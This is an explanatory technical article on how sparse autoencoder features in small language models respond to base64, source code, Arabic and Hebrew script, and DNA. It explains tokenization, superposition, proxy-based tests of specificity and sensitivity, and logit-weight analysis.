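# Base64, code, script and DNA features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

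## Encoded text, tokens and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of components called features, most of which are zero at any moment. In language models, some features stay active through a whole passage in one format, such as base64 (a way of writing any data as letters and digits), source code, Arabic script or DNA sequences. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented ones, which come from a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic.

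Language models take text as input in short chunks called tokens. A feature that is active on every token of a base64 string may be a feature for base64, but it could also be responding to the mix of capital and small letters, to tokens that rarely occur in ordinary prose, or to English text that the string may encode. It could also reflect the training text, or the way SAEs work, more than anything the language model does with the string, and later research gives some support to this doubt.

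### Base64

Many older systems, including email, could carry only plain text. Base64 lets such systems carry any data by rewriting it in 64 plain-text characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard version. The encoder takes the input three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six bits. Six bits have 64 possible values, which gives Base64 its name, and each value has its own character. Capital letters stand for 0 to 25, small letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, + for 62 and / for 63.

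| Step | "Cat" | "aCat" |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 01000011 01100001 01110100 | 01100001 01000011 01100001 01110100 |
| Groups of six | 010000 110110 000101 110100 | 011000 010100 001101 100001 011101 000000 |
| Values | 16, 54, 5, 52 | 24, 20, 13, 33, 29, 0 |
| Output | Q2F0 | YUNhdA== |

(In "aCat" the last letter is alone in its group, so the encoder fills up with zero bits and adds two equals signs as padding.)

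The letters do not map one to one onto Base64 characters. In Q2F0, the encoding of "Cat", the 2 carries the last two bits of C and the first four bits of a. Adding one letter in front shifts the bits of "Cat" by eight places, so they are grouped differently and none of the characters in Q2F0 remain. Adding two letters changes the grouping again, and "aaCat" becomes YWFDYXQ=. Adding three shifts the bits by a full 24-bit block, which restores the original grouping, so "aaaCat" becomes YWFhQ2F0.

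A word can take three basic forms in base64, depending on where it starts within a group of three bytes, and the characters at either end also depend on the neighbouring letters. The documentation of YARA, a pattern-matching tool used to search files for malicious code, lists the three strings that the tool looks for when a user wants base64 copies of the phrase "This program cannot". These strings begin VGhpcyBw, RoaXMgcH and UaGlzIHB. A comment in the source code of YARA-X, a rewrite of the tool in Rust, gives the general rule that the base64 form of any data containing a given word must include one of three strings.

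This makes the content of a base64 string much harder for a language model to recognize than its format. A feature for the word "Cat" inside base64 would have to respond to three strings with nothing visible in common, while a feature for base64 can rely on how the characters look. Claiming that a feature represents the encoded word therefore requires much more evidence than claiming that it represents base64.

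Some traces of the content survive, however. In ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation, every byte begins with a 0 bit. When the input is plain English, the first character of each group of four therefore falls in the first half of the base64 alphabet (A–Z and a–f), whereas with random data it can be any of the 64 characters. Josefsson lists such patterns as a security matter, noting that encoded data has a "characteristic probability distribution". A network could learn to use these statistics to distinguish encoded text from encoded random data without decoding either.

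### How text becomes tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model's basic task is to predict the next token from the ones so far. Most tokenizers use some variant of byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes briefly. The tokenizer starts with single characters (strictly, single bytes), counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large body of text, adds the most common pair to its vocabulary as a new token, and merges that pair wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. It then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text.

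*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these systems, includes a toy example using the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede.

Common words become single tokens this way, but few long stretches of base64 recur, so base64 strings are split into short pieces such as zf, mF and Gp. The splits are unrelated to base64's groups of four characters, so the tokens are also misaligned with the bytes they encode.

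The procedure is also deterministic, so the same text always yields the same tokens, although many other token sequences would spell it equally well (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) illustrates a side effect with a toy language that has the letters A and B. If the tokenizer always merges two adjacent As into the token AA, the token A is never followed by another token A, so that continuation has zero probability, however often the two letters were adjacent in the original text.

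The tokenizer that Bricken and colleagues used merges adjacent digits, so it would split a string as [Bq][89][mp], never as [Bq][8][9][mp]. The token after a single-digit token is therefore predictably not a digit, even where the characters themselves are random. One of the base64 features in the study depends on this quirk.

Not every model has this quirk. Plain BPE, which Singh and Strouse list for GPT-3 and Claude 2.1, merges longer numbers haphazardly, so 710 may have its own token while 711 has none. Llama 1 and 2 keep every digit separate, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into three-digit chunks from the left. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while the latest open GPT models and newer Llama versions have a token for every number of one to three digits. The token counts in *Categorical Perception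 in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) indicate that Gemma, Mistral and Phi also use single digits. When every digit is a separate token, a digit token gives no hint of this kind about whether another digit follows, so there is no reason to expect the same digit feature in Gemma or Qwen.

A single letter in a non-Latin script can be split into several tokens. Unicode gives every character a number, and UTF-8, the usual way of storing those numbers, uses one to four bytes for each. Tokenizers of the type introduced with GPT-2 work on these bytes rather than on characters, as *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains. A letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three bytes. If the tokenizer's training text contained too little Devanagari for it to learn to merge those bytes, each letter becomes three tokens. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the Arabic letter ث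 becomes two tokens, `\xd8` and `\xab` (the notation gives each byte's value in hexadecimal), and the Tamil letter ண becomes `\xe0\xae` and `\xa3`. The first token roughly identifies the script, and the second identifies the letter.

Chinese is tokenized less consistently. Many common characters have their own tokens while the rest are split, and their leading bytes cover a wider range. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) finds that byte tokens from E4 to ED are much more frequent than others in Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Because of such byte tokens, an apparent "Arabic feature" that is active only on `\xd8` may just detect one byte, which requires no information beyond the current token.

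### Neurons and superposition

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer adds to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, replaces negative entries with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to the original length. Each entry of the long middle vector is a neuron, and its value for a given token is the neuron's activation.

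Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own combination of neurons (a direction in the space of activations), and these directions overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three arrows of length one fit into it at angles of 120 degrees. The dot product of any two, which measures their overlap, is −½, and ReLU turns that into zero. If only one of the three features is active at a time, a later layer can identify it without error. If two are active together, the layer reads each at half strength. Superposition therefore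 causes little error for features that rarely occur together, such as those for languages and formats, since a token is hardly ever part of Arabic prose and a base64 string at once.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) documents what looks like a real case in Pythia, a family of open language models. Three neurons in the same layer respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations picks out "social security" almost perfectly.

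Training can favour neurons with several meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. This persuaded the team to stop trying to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning, and to decompose the activations of an already trained model instead.

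### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes the vector x of MLP activations at one token and computes two things:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector b_d, which serves as a kind of centre for the data, from x, multiplies the result by the matrix W_e, and adds a second fixed vector b_e, which acts as a set of thresholds. ReLU then sets negative values to zero. Each entry of the resulting vector f is one feature's activation on that token. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and together these directions form the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, to get x̂, an approximate reconstruction of x.

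Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following as small as possible, on average over a very large number of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature activations times a constant λ. It chooses among combinations of features that reconstruct a vector equally well. For example, the three arrows in the plane add up to zero, so the first arrow on its own is the same vector as twice the first plus one each of the other two, or five times the first plus four each of the others. The activations in these combinations sum to 1, 4 and 13, so the penalty selects the first, which uses a single feature.

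A sparse autoencoder could lower its sparsity penalty without using fewer features by making the activations tiny and the directions long. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction at length one, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who developed much the same method in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Cunningham's group used one matrix for encoding and decoding, so the same direction detects a feature and rebuilds it. Bricken's group used two, and found that features with similar decoder directions had encoder weights that were further apart, which helps keep one feature from responding to another's inputs.

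The loss does not refer to base64 or any other category. People name the features afterwards by looking at where they are active, and the names can be wrong. The loss does not refer to the language model's predictions either, so if a feature changes those predictions in a way that fits its name, that is separate evidence for the name. There is no theory for choosing λ. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of a dictionary's quality and did not find one. Instead, they read examples by hand, checked how often features were active, measured the reconstruction error and tested on toy data where they knew the right answer.

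### The one-layer model and its dictionaries

The model is about as small as a transformer can be while still posing the problem. It has one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and a 128-entry vector for each token. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. They expected a small model to have fewer features to find, and they could train it for a very long time with little compute. Almost nothing comes after the MLP layer except the final step that scores each possible next token, so a feature's effect on those scores is close to linear and easy to calculate. Bricken and colleagues concede that this simplicity makes their results less certain to hold in deeper models.

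To train the SAEs, they ran the model on 40 million passages and kept the MLP activations at 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. Each SAE was trained on a little over 8 billion of them, without repeats. Some features stopped responding to any input during training, so at four points the team reset them to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

They trained many dictionaries on the same model, from 512 features (as many as there are neurons) to 131,072 (256 times as many). The model is called A, and the dictionaries A/0, A/1 and A/2 have 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. A/1/2357 is feature number 2357 in A/1. A second model, B, had the same design and training text but a different random starting point, and B/1 is its counterpart to A/1. Later researchers use these labels too.

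Most of the detailed work concerns A/1. Of its 4,096 features, 168 were never active on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active less than once in a million tokens and had other odd properties, which leaves 3,636 for study. When the team replaced the real MLP activations with A/1's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. The largest dictionary, A/5, kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise treating these percentages with considerable caution, because the baseline, a model with its MLP switched off, predicts so poorly that the reconstructions look better than they are. Even at face value, A/1 misses about a fifth of what the layer contributes. Failing to find a feature for some format in A/1 is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

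### Context features and token-in-context features

A context feature is active on most tokens in a certain kind of passage, whatever those tokens are. An encoding-context feature is a context feature whose context is a format, such as base64, source code, a script or DNA letters. A token-in-context feature is active only on one token, or one kind of token, in one context. Bricken and colleagues give the examples of "the" in mathematical prose (A/0/341) and "<" in HTML (A/0/20). The number of such features surprised them. One of their larger dictionaries has more than a hundred that respond mainly to "the", each in a different setting.

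The token fr is a good test case because it is a common abbreviation for French and can also plausibly appear in base64. A context feature for base64 should be active on fr inside a base64 string, and on neighbouring tokens such as zf and Gp, but not on fr in a list of languages. A token-in-context feature for fr in base64 would be active only on fr within the string. A feature that is active on fr everywhere does not depend on context. The letters CAT are similarly ambiguous, since they can be an English word or part of a DNA sequence.

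The idea predates SAEs. Anthropic researchers had found a neuron that responded to base64 in a one-layer model with SoLU, an activation function they had designed to make neurons easier to interpret. People in the field informally called such neurons context neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* later defined a context feature as a high-level description of all or most tokens in a sequence, such as "is French" or "is Python code", and a context neuron as a neuron that represents one by itself. For that paper, researchers averaged each neuron's activation over whole passages, trained simple classifiers to predict a passage's language or source from a few neurons, and examined the neurons that did best. They found one for French, one for code in the programming language Go and one for US patents. The Go neuron is active on the word "return", which many programming languages share, only when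 the surrounding code is Go.

They also set the neurons to zero to measure how much the models depended on them. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, zeroing one neuron raised the average loss on French passages by 8%. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the increase was 0.2%. Single neurons can represent a context, but larger models seem to depend much less on any one of them.

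An average over a passage can mislead, because a neuron that responds only to French nouns would also score highly on French text. The researchers therefore recorded activations token by token and found that the activations did not exactly match the boundaries of the code or French text. Many of the code neurons stop activating inside comments, which are part of the file but read like English. The French neuron responds to a French name in the middle of an English sentence.

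## Testing what a feature responds to

Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the passages on which it is most active, but these top examples are poor evidence that the name is right. Bricken and colleagues point out that many neurons look consistent in their top examples but respond to unrelated things at lower activations. Top examples for a supposed base64 feature also leave out every base64 string on which the feature is inactive.

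The team therefore checked two properties over the whole range of activations. A feature has high specificity if the format is usually present when the feature is active. It has high sensitivity if the feature is usually active when the format is present. They gave specificity more weight because, unlike a polysemantic neuron, a feature that is active only in one rare format cannot be responding to several unrelated kinds of text.

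A hypothesis about what a feature responds to has to be specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. Features for base64, letters inside base64, mixed capitals and rare tokens could all have the same top examples, but they should respond differently to hexadecimal numbers, digits inside base64, variable names such as getElementById and unusual surnames.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small formal language for writing such hypotheses. An expression can match an exact string, all forms of a word, or a whole category such as colours. A modifier can restrict any of these to one context, which distinguishes "the token fr" from "the token fr inside base64". In tests on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary sentences and much shorter than those from one standard method (a median of 41 characters against 139).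 Scoring them required two kinds of test. In the first, a language model wrote new examples from the description, and if the description was too broad, some of those examples did not activate the feature. Descriptions that were too narrow passed this test, so the second checked whether the description matched the feature's known examples.

### Proxies

Checking a hypothesis on millions of tokens requires a label for each token that does not depend on the feature. Bricken and colleagues computed one from the text alone and called it a proxy:

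log [ P(s | format) / P(s) ]

Here s is a string, P(s | format) is its probability if the text is in the format, and P(s) is its probability across all the training text. A positive score means the string is more likely in the format than in general. The score is a logarithm because features add to the model's next-token scores, which are also on a logarithmic scale, so training should favour features that track log-probabilities.

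P(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of the tokens in s, ignoring their order. The base64 model gives each of the 64 characters a probability of 1/64 and every other character 10⁻¹⁰, and multiplies these over the string. The DNA model gives A, T, C and G a probability of 1/4 each. Since a feature can also depend on earlier tokens, the score used is the highest among different stretches of text ending at the current token.

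Suppose a passage ends with an opening quotation mark and the base64 tokens zf, Gp and fr. The frequencies below are invented for illustration, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Assumed frequency | log P(token given base64) | log P(token) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " | 1 in 200 | −23.0 | −5.3 | −17.7 |
| zf | 1 in 1,000,000 | −8.3 | −13.8 | +5.5 |
| Gp | 1 in 500,000 | −8.3 | −13.1 | +4.8 |
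| fr | 1 in 10,000 | −8.3 | −9.2 | +0.9 |

At the token "fr", the stretch "fr" scores 0.9, "Gpfr" scores 5.7 and "zfGpfr" scores 11.2. Including the quotation mark lowers the score to −6.5. The proxy's value at "fr" is therefore 11.2, meaning the three tokens in "zfGpfr" are about 73,000 times as likely in random base64 as in general text.

A weakness of this model is that, with a cutoff at zero, it counts short and fairly uncommon tokens as base64 wherever they occur. In a list of language codes, with a quotation mark on either side, fr would still score 0.9 by itself. Any two-character token made of base64 characters gets a positive score if its frequency is below 1 in 4,096 (64 × 64), and any single letter or digit does if its frequency is below 1 in 64. Long common words get negative scores, such as −15.7 for "return" at an assumed frequency of 1 in 10,000.

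The same problem is worse for DNA. The DNA model gives CAT a probability of 1/64, far above its frequency in ordinary text, so any CAT in capitals would count as DNA. For this proxy, Bricken and colleagues therefore scored only groups of at least two tokens.

For Arabic and Hebrew they relied on Unicode, which assigns each script its own blocks of character numbers (U+0600 to U+06FF is the main one for Arabic). By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) equals P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic). Dividing by P(s) leaves a simpler score:

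log [ P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ]

*Towards Monosemanticity* sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string s belongs to an Arabic Unicode block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. For a token that is only part of a character, such as `\xd8`, it uses the share of sampled occurrences that were Arabic. The score is the natural log of P(Arabic | s) divided by Arabic's share of the text. If that share is 0.13%, a fully Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with one non-Arabic character about −16.4, so the proxy is close to a yes-or-no label. It also counts spaces and shared punctuation as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

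### Measuring agreement

The names of these measures vary between papers. Most machine learning papers call Bricken's specificity "precision" and sensitivity "recall". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, swap the two terms because they treat the description as a prediction of the feature's activity. Their "recall" is the share of active inputs that contain the concept. In medical statistics, specificity is the share of negative cases that test negative. This is near 100% for almost any sparse feature, so it is of little use here.

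Some scores are useless for rare formats. If 0.13% of tokens are Arabic, a feature that is never active still agrees with the proxy on 99.87% of tokens. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting correct labels, either deleting half of the positive labels at random or doubling their number with false ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Accuracy fell for only 24% of units (mostly neurons) when labels were missing and 70% when there were extra ones. Pearson correlation fell for more than 99% in both tests when the inputs were a uniform random sample. When half of the sample consisted of the most active inputs, a common shortcut, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the test with false labels. A researcher using that shortcut could easily accept a description that is too broad.

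Bricken and colleagues used Pearson correlation, calculated over 40 million tokens for the Arabic feature. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (Crall, 2023) proves that when two yes-or-no labels are both "no" in almost every case, their correlation approaches the square root of precision times recall. The squared correlation is therefore roughly precision (here called specificity) times recall (sensitivity). This is only a guide to the four results, because feature activations are graded.

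| Feature | Format | Correlation with proxy | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/1/2937 | DNA | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A/1/3450 | Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| A/1/416 | Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| A/1/2357 | Base64 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A low product can come from low specificity, low sensitivity or a proxy that matches the format poorly. Telling these apart requires looking at the tokens where the feature and proxy disagree.

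### Arabic and Hebrew script

The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, is active on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, a share more than 600 times as large. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where the activation is above 5. Even tokens on which the feature is barely active are almost 200 times as likely as a random token to be in Arabic script.

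No single neuron closely matches the Arabic script feature. When Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples, they found only one. Just one of its examples was in Arabic, and 18 of the other 19 were in English. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture.

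Sensitivity is lower. If the feature were simply on or off, a specificity of 81% and a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. Some of the Arabic tokens it misses follow a pattern. In a random sample, the feature was inactive on all five instances of the prefix ال ("al-", the Arabic definite article). Where the tokenizer splits a letter in two, the feature is typically active only on the second token. Other features in the same dictionary cover these gaps. They hardly matter for detecting whether a passage contains Arabic, since the next token or two will activate the feature. But a count of Arabic tokens based on this feature would miss many of them, and switching it off would leave some of what the model represents about the script.

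Several things lower the Hebrew feature's correlation with its proxy to 0.55. At high activations the feature is quite specific to Hebrew, and many of the apparent exceptions are spaces and punctuation, which the proxy always counts as non-Hebrew. The feature also has real shortcomings. It is weakly active on other languages, especially those with non-Latin scripts, and it may miss `\xd7`, the first byte of most Hebrew letters, on which a different feature is active. A better proxy would label a space between two Hebrew words as Hebrew, but this would remove only the first kind of error.

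### DNA

The DNA proxy is often worse than the feature at identifying DNA. It requires an unbroken run of A, T, C and G, but researchers also write DNA with spaces, punctuation and gaps for missing bases. Bricken and colleagues drew random examples at four levels of activation, including zero, and sorted them by whether the proxy was positive. In all but two of the cases where the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature was active on DNA containing characters the proxy doesn't allow. One example was TGG AGT, where the space makes the proxy negative.

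Another example was 5'-TCT, where 5' is the chemical name for one end of a DNA strand. The feature is active on the punctuation before TCT, which is not DNA but is a good sign that DNA will follow. In one example of the opposite error, the proxy was positive but the feature did not become active until the next token. The feature can miss the first few tokens of a sequence, perhaps because a few capital letters are not enough to identify DNA. By the end of a long sequence, it is the only active feature.

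All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA. These examples and the disagreements suggest that the correlation of 0.80 understates how well the feature tracks DNA. But judging disagreements by eye tends to favour the hypothesis, because an examiner who expects DNA will look for reasons to count a doubtful case. It would be safer to add the exceptions to a new proxy, for instance by allowing spaces, hyphens and the letter N (the usual symbol for an unknown base), and to run it on fresh text. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a description on data that wasn't used to come up with it.

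### Base64

A correlation of 0.38 between a feature and a base64 proxy can mean that either the feature or the proxy is too broad. The square of 0.38 is about 0.14, or one in seven. The feature might be active on all base64 and on six times as much other text. Or it might be active only on base64, while the proxy also marks six times as much other text.

The random examples at each activation level support the second, because they show that A/1/2357 is quite specific to base64. Bricken and colleagues believe that the correlation is low mostly because the proxy is too broad. Their main example is hexadecimal, a notation for numbers that uses only 0–9 and A–F. All 16 of its characters belong to the base64 alphabet, and hexadecimal strings are unlike ordinary text, so they score highly on the base64 proxy. A separate feature, A/1/3817, predicts them. A/1/2357 therefore draws a distinction that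 the proxy lacks, which lowers the correlation.

Hexadecimal is probably not the only problem, since capital-letter DNA sequences and many of the short, uncommon tokens discussed above also consist of base64 characters. Some of the shortfall comes from the feature itself, which is inactive on single digits inside base64 strings, where one of its two companion features is active. But its closest counterpart in the second model correlates with it at 0.85, far better than the proxy does, so both models seem to have a similar category that the proxy doesn't capture.

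The explanation is easy to test. Bricken and colleagues also found this kind of proxy useful for hexadecimal, although they did not use that version in their study. A hexadecimal model gives each character a probability of 1/16, four times the base64 figure, so it gives a string of 32 hexadecimal digits about 10¹⁹ (4³²) times the probability that the base64 model does. A random base64 string of that length has only a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of consisting entirely of hexadecimal digits, so the two formats are easy to separate. One could label each string with whichever format fits it best and recalculate the correlation. A large rise would confirm that the proxy was at fault. If the correlation stayed near 0.4, the feature's own gaps would be the more likely cause.

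Similarly, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, high precision with low recall may mean that a neuron represents something narrower than the label. Low precision with high recall may mean that it represents something broader or several unrelated things. A feature for letters inside base64 would show high precision and low recall even if the base64 label were perfect.

### Weak activations

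Weak activations are harder to interpret in all of these features. Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's range into 11 equal intervals and had an annotator score examples from each interval. Examples from the higher intervals fitted the proposed interpretations better. The team suggests that some learned directions may be at a slight angle to the right ones. A tilted direction overlaps with directions it should be independent of, so unrelated inputs produce small activations, while the intended input still produces large ones.

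In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the next-token scores is close to linear, so an activation of 5 has about ten times the effect of one of 0.5. Because small activations matter less, Bricken and colleagues also plotted the Arabic feature's activations weighted by their size, and most of the total came from Arabic text. The argument is weaker for deeper models, where later layers can respond disproportionately to a small change.

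Ignoring activations below a threshold makes the rest easier to interpret. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that raising the threshold improved interpretation scores but left fewer features to interpret. For a single feature, raising the threshold reduces sensitivity. Counting A/1/3450 as active only above 5 raises its specificity from 81% to 98%, but every Arabic token with a weaker activation then counts as a miss. A specificity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

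Later automated methods have the same limitation. *FADE* (2025) includes a purity score, which measures whether strong activations are exclusive to the proposed concept. The score can reveal that a feature responds strongly to several things, but a high score doesn't guarantee that weak activations are also exclusive to the concept.

### Testing on new text

Natural text contains only some of the possible cases, so it can also help to write new ones. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a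 fifth. Poor imitations explain little of this result. Human judges looked at a sample of the new passages that failed to activate their feature and rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating passages. A feature with a clear theme can therefore still fail to activate on much of the text that fits the theme. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries.

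Some of this may not apply to context features. Tian and colleagues cut each example to ten tokens on either side of the active one and excluded features that often stopped responding to the shortened text. That rule may exclude features that need a long run of base64 or DNA to activate.

A short program can generate test passages for encodings, so their labels are certain. It could encode random bytes and English sentences in base64, write the same data in hexadecimal, and produce random letters with the same proportion of capitals as the base64. A feature for mixed capitals should also be active on the random letters. If a feature is active only on the encoded English, its category is narrower than base64. The tests need to include formats that the hypothesis excludes. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated examples tend to favour descriptions that are too narrow, because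 the examples never cover everything the concept applies to.

### How representative the four features are

Bricken and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" the Base64, DNA, Arabic and Hebrew features because they were easy to analyse. Each format has distinctive characters, so a few lines of code can recognise it. A feature for text about fantasy games, one of their examples, would be hard to test this way because no such rule exists. The four features show that an SAE can find features specific to a format, but not how often it does.

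In a broader check based on human judgement, one of the study's authors scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Each score was out of 14 and covered confidence, consistency, specificity and fit with the feature's effects on the next token. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. This is good evidence that the four features are not isolated successes, although a coherent interpretation is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent label over millions of tokens.

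### A proxy for source code

Source code uses the same letters as English, its punctuation also occurs in mathematics and web addresses, and its comments are often ordinary prose. A proxy for code must therefore rely on how often characters and short sequences occur together.

The most direct way is to keep the formula and replace the character model. This would mean estimating the frequencies of short sequences (n-grams) in a collection of code and in the training text as a whole, then taking the log of the ratio. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) uses the same idea to find text that resembles a target collection. It hashes n-grams into 10,000 groups and compares their frequencies in the target and in the raw text. The method scored the whole Pile in under five hours.

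A classifier that estimates the probability that a string is code can serve the same purpose. Bayes' rule turns that estimate into a proxy, as it did for Arabic. For example, if the estimate is 0.9 and code makes up 10% of the text, the score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The classifier's training examples should contain a realistic share of code, or its probabilities will need correcting first.

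In *Natural Language or Not (NLoN)*, Mäntylä, Calefato and Claes (2018) built a model that separates natural language from code, logs and similar text, line by line. It uses three-character sequences and 11 simple cues, including the share of special characters, the number of very common English words, and whether the line ends in a character such as { or ;. They trained it on 2,000 hand-labelled lines from each of three sources: bug reports, chat messages and emails. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random line of natural language above a random line of anything else) was between 0.976 and 0.987. When they trained it on bug reports and chat and tested it on emails, the AUC dropped to 0.913. They recommend labelling new lines for each source, which takes about four hours.

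What a code classifier learns depends on its counterexamples. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes one trained on code from the programming site Stack Overflow and chat messages from the streaming site Twitch. That may be enough for its intended purpose of spotting stray prose among code samples. But it could mislead as a proxy for a code feature, because formal or technical writing may look more like code than like Twitch chat. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes the same problem with politicians, where a test that uses only random words as counterexamples cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for people in general. For code, the counterexamples should include mathematical formulas, web addresses, configuration files, error logs and technical prose.

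Labels based on a file's source, such as "Python file on GitHub", are easy to get but mark every comment as code. Mäntylä and colleagues instead labelled any line containing both code and natural language as natural language. The first rule makes a good code feature seem insensitive if it is inactive in comments, and the second makes it seem unspecific if it is active on code within a sentence. It is better to give comments and mixed lines their own labels and report the results for each.

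Feature activations also vary from token to token, while these classifiers score whole lines. One solution is to score stretches of text that end at each token, as Bricken and colleagues did, with a minimum length so that a single bracket does not count as code. Even then, the proxy will be less certain than one based on an alphabet. Someone who cannot see the activations could label a sample of the tokens on which the proxy and the feature disagree, to show which of the two is usually wrong.

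## Testing what a feature does to the model's predictions

A feature can match a format closely even if the language model makes no use of it. An SAE finds patterns in activations, and some of those patterns may simply carry over from the training text, where base64 tokens occur next to other base64 tokens. The model's output provides a separate test. The SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained had no access to it, so if a base64 feature makes base64 tokens more likely, the effect comes from weights that played no part in the SAE's training. (A control with shuffled weights addresses a different question, which is how much of the activation pattern comes from the text.)

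### Logit weights

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a researcher can estimate a feature's effect on these scores from the weights, without running any text. Bricken and colleagues call the result the feature's logit weights:

d W_down π L W_unembed

Here d is the feature's direction, with one number for each of the 512 neurons. W_down is the second matrix of the MLP layer, which turns those 512 numbers into the 128-entry vector that the layer adds for each token. Before scoring the next token, the model normalises this vector by subtracting its mean and rescaling it. The matrix π does the subtraction, and L approximates the rescaling with a fixed factor for each entry. The last matrix, W_unembed, converts the result into one number, called a logit, for each token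 in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the team shifted each feature's weights to give them a median of zero.

Multiplying a token's logit weight by the feature's activation gives the approximate change in that token's logit. For example, a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4 would raise the logit by about 2, which would multiply the token's odds by e², or about 7.4.

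The logit weights of the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, form two separate groups. Nearly all tokens have weights near zero. A much smaller group, with much higher weights, contains Arabic characters and the byte tokens `\xd8` and `\xd9`, which begin many Arabic letters. The Hebrew feature has a similar second group, which includes `\xd7`. Every top token for the DNA feature is a combination of the four DNA letters, such as AGT or GCC.

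The base64 feature, A/1/2357, also has a group of strongly favoured tokens, but the transition to the rest is gradual. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to how exclusive the tokens are to one context. Arabic characters rarely occur outside Arabic script, whereas "fr" often occurs outside base64. The model may already give "fr" a fairly high score because it abbreviates French, so it makes sense for the feature to raise that score only slightly.

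The proxy formula from the previous section expresses the same idea. If a model otherwise predicted each token at its overall frequency, the token's proxy score would be the right correction to that prediction inside base64. In that section's example, the score was high for zf and Gp, low for fr and strongly negative for "return". Tokens made of English letters can fall anywhere along this scale. The Arabic proxy is close to a yes-or-no label, which is why there are two groups.

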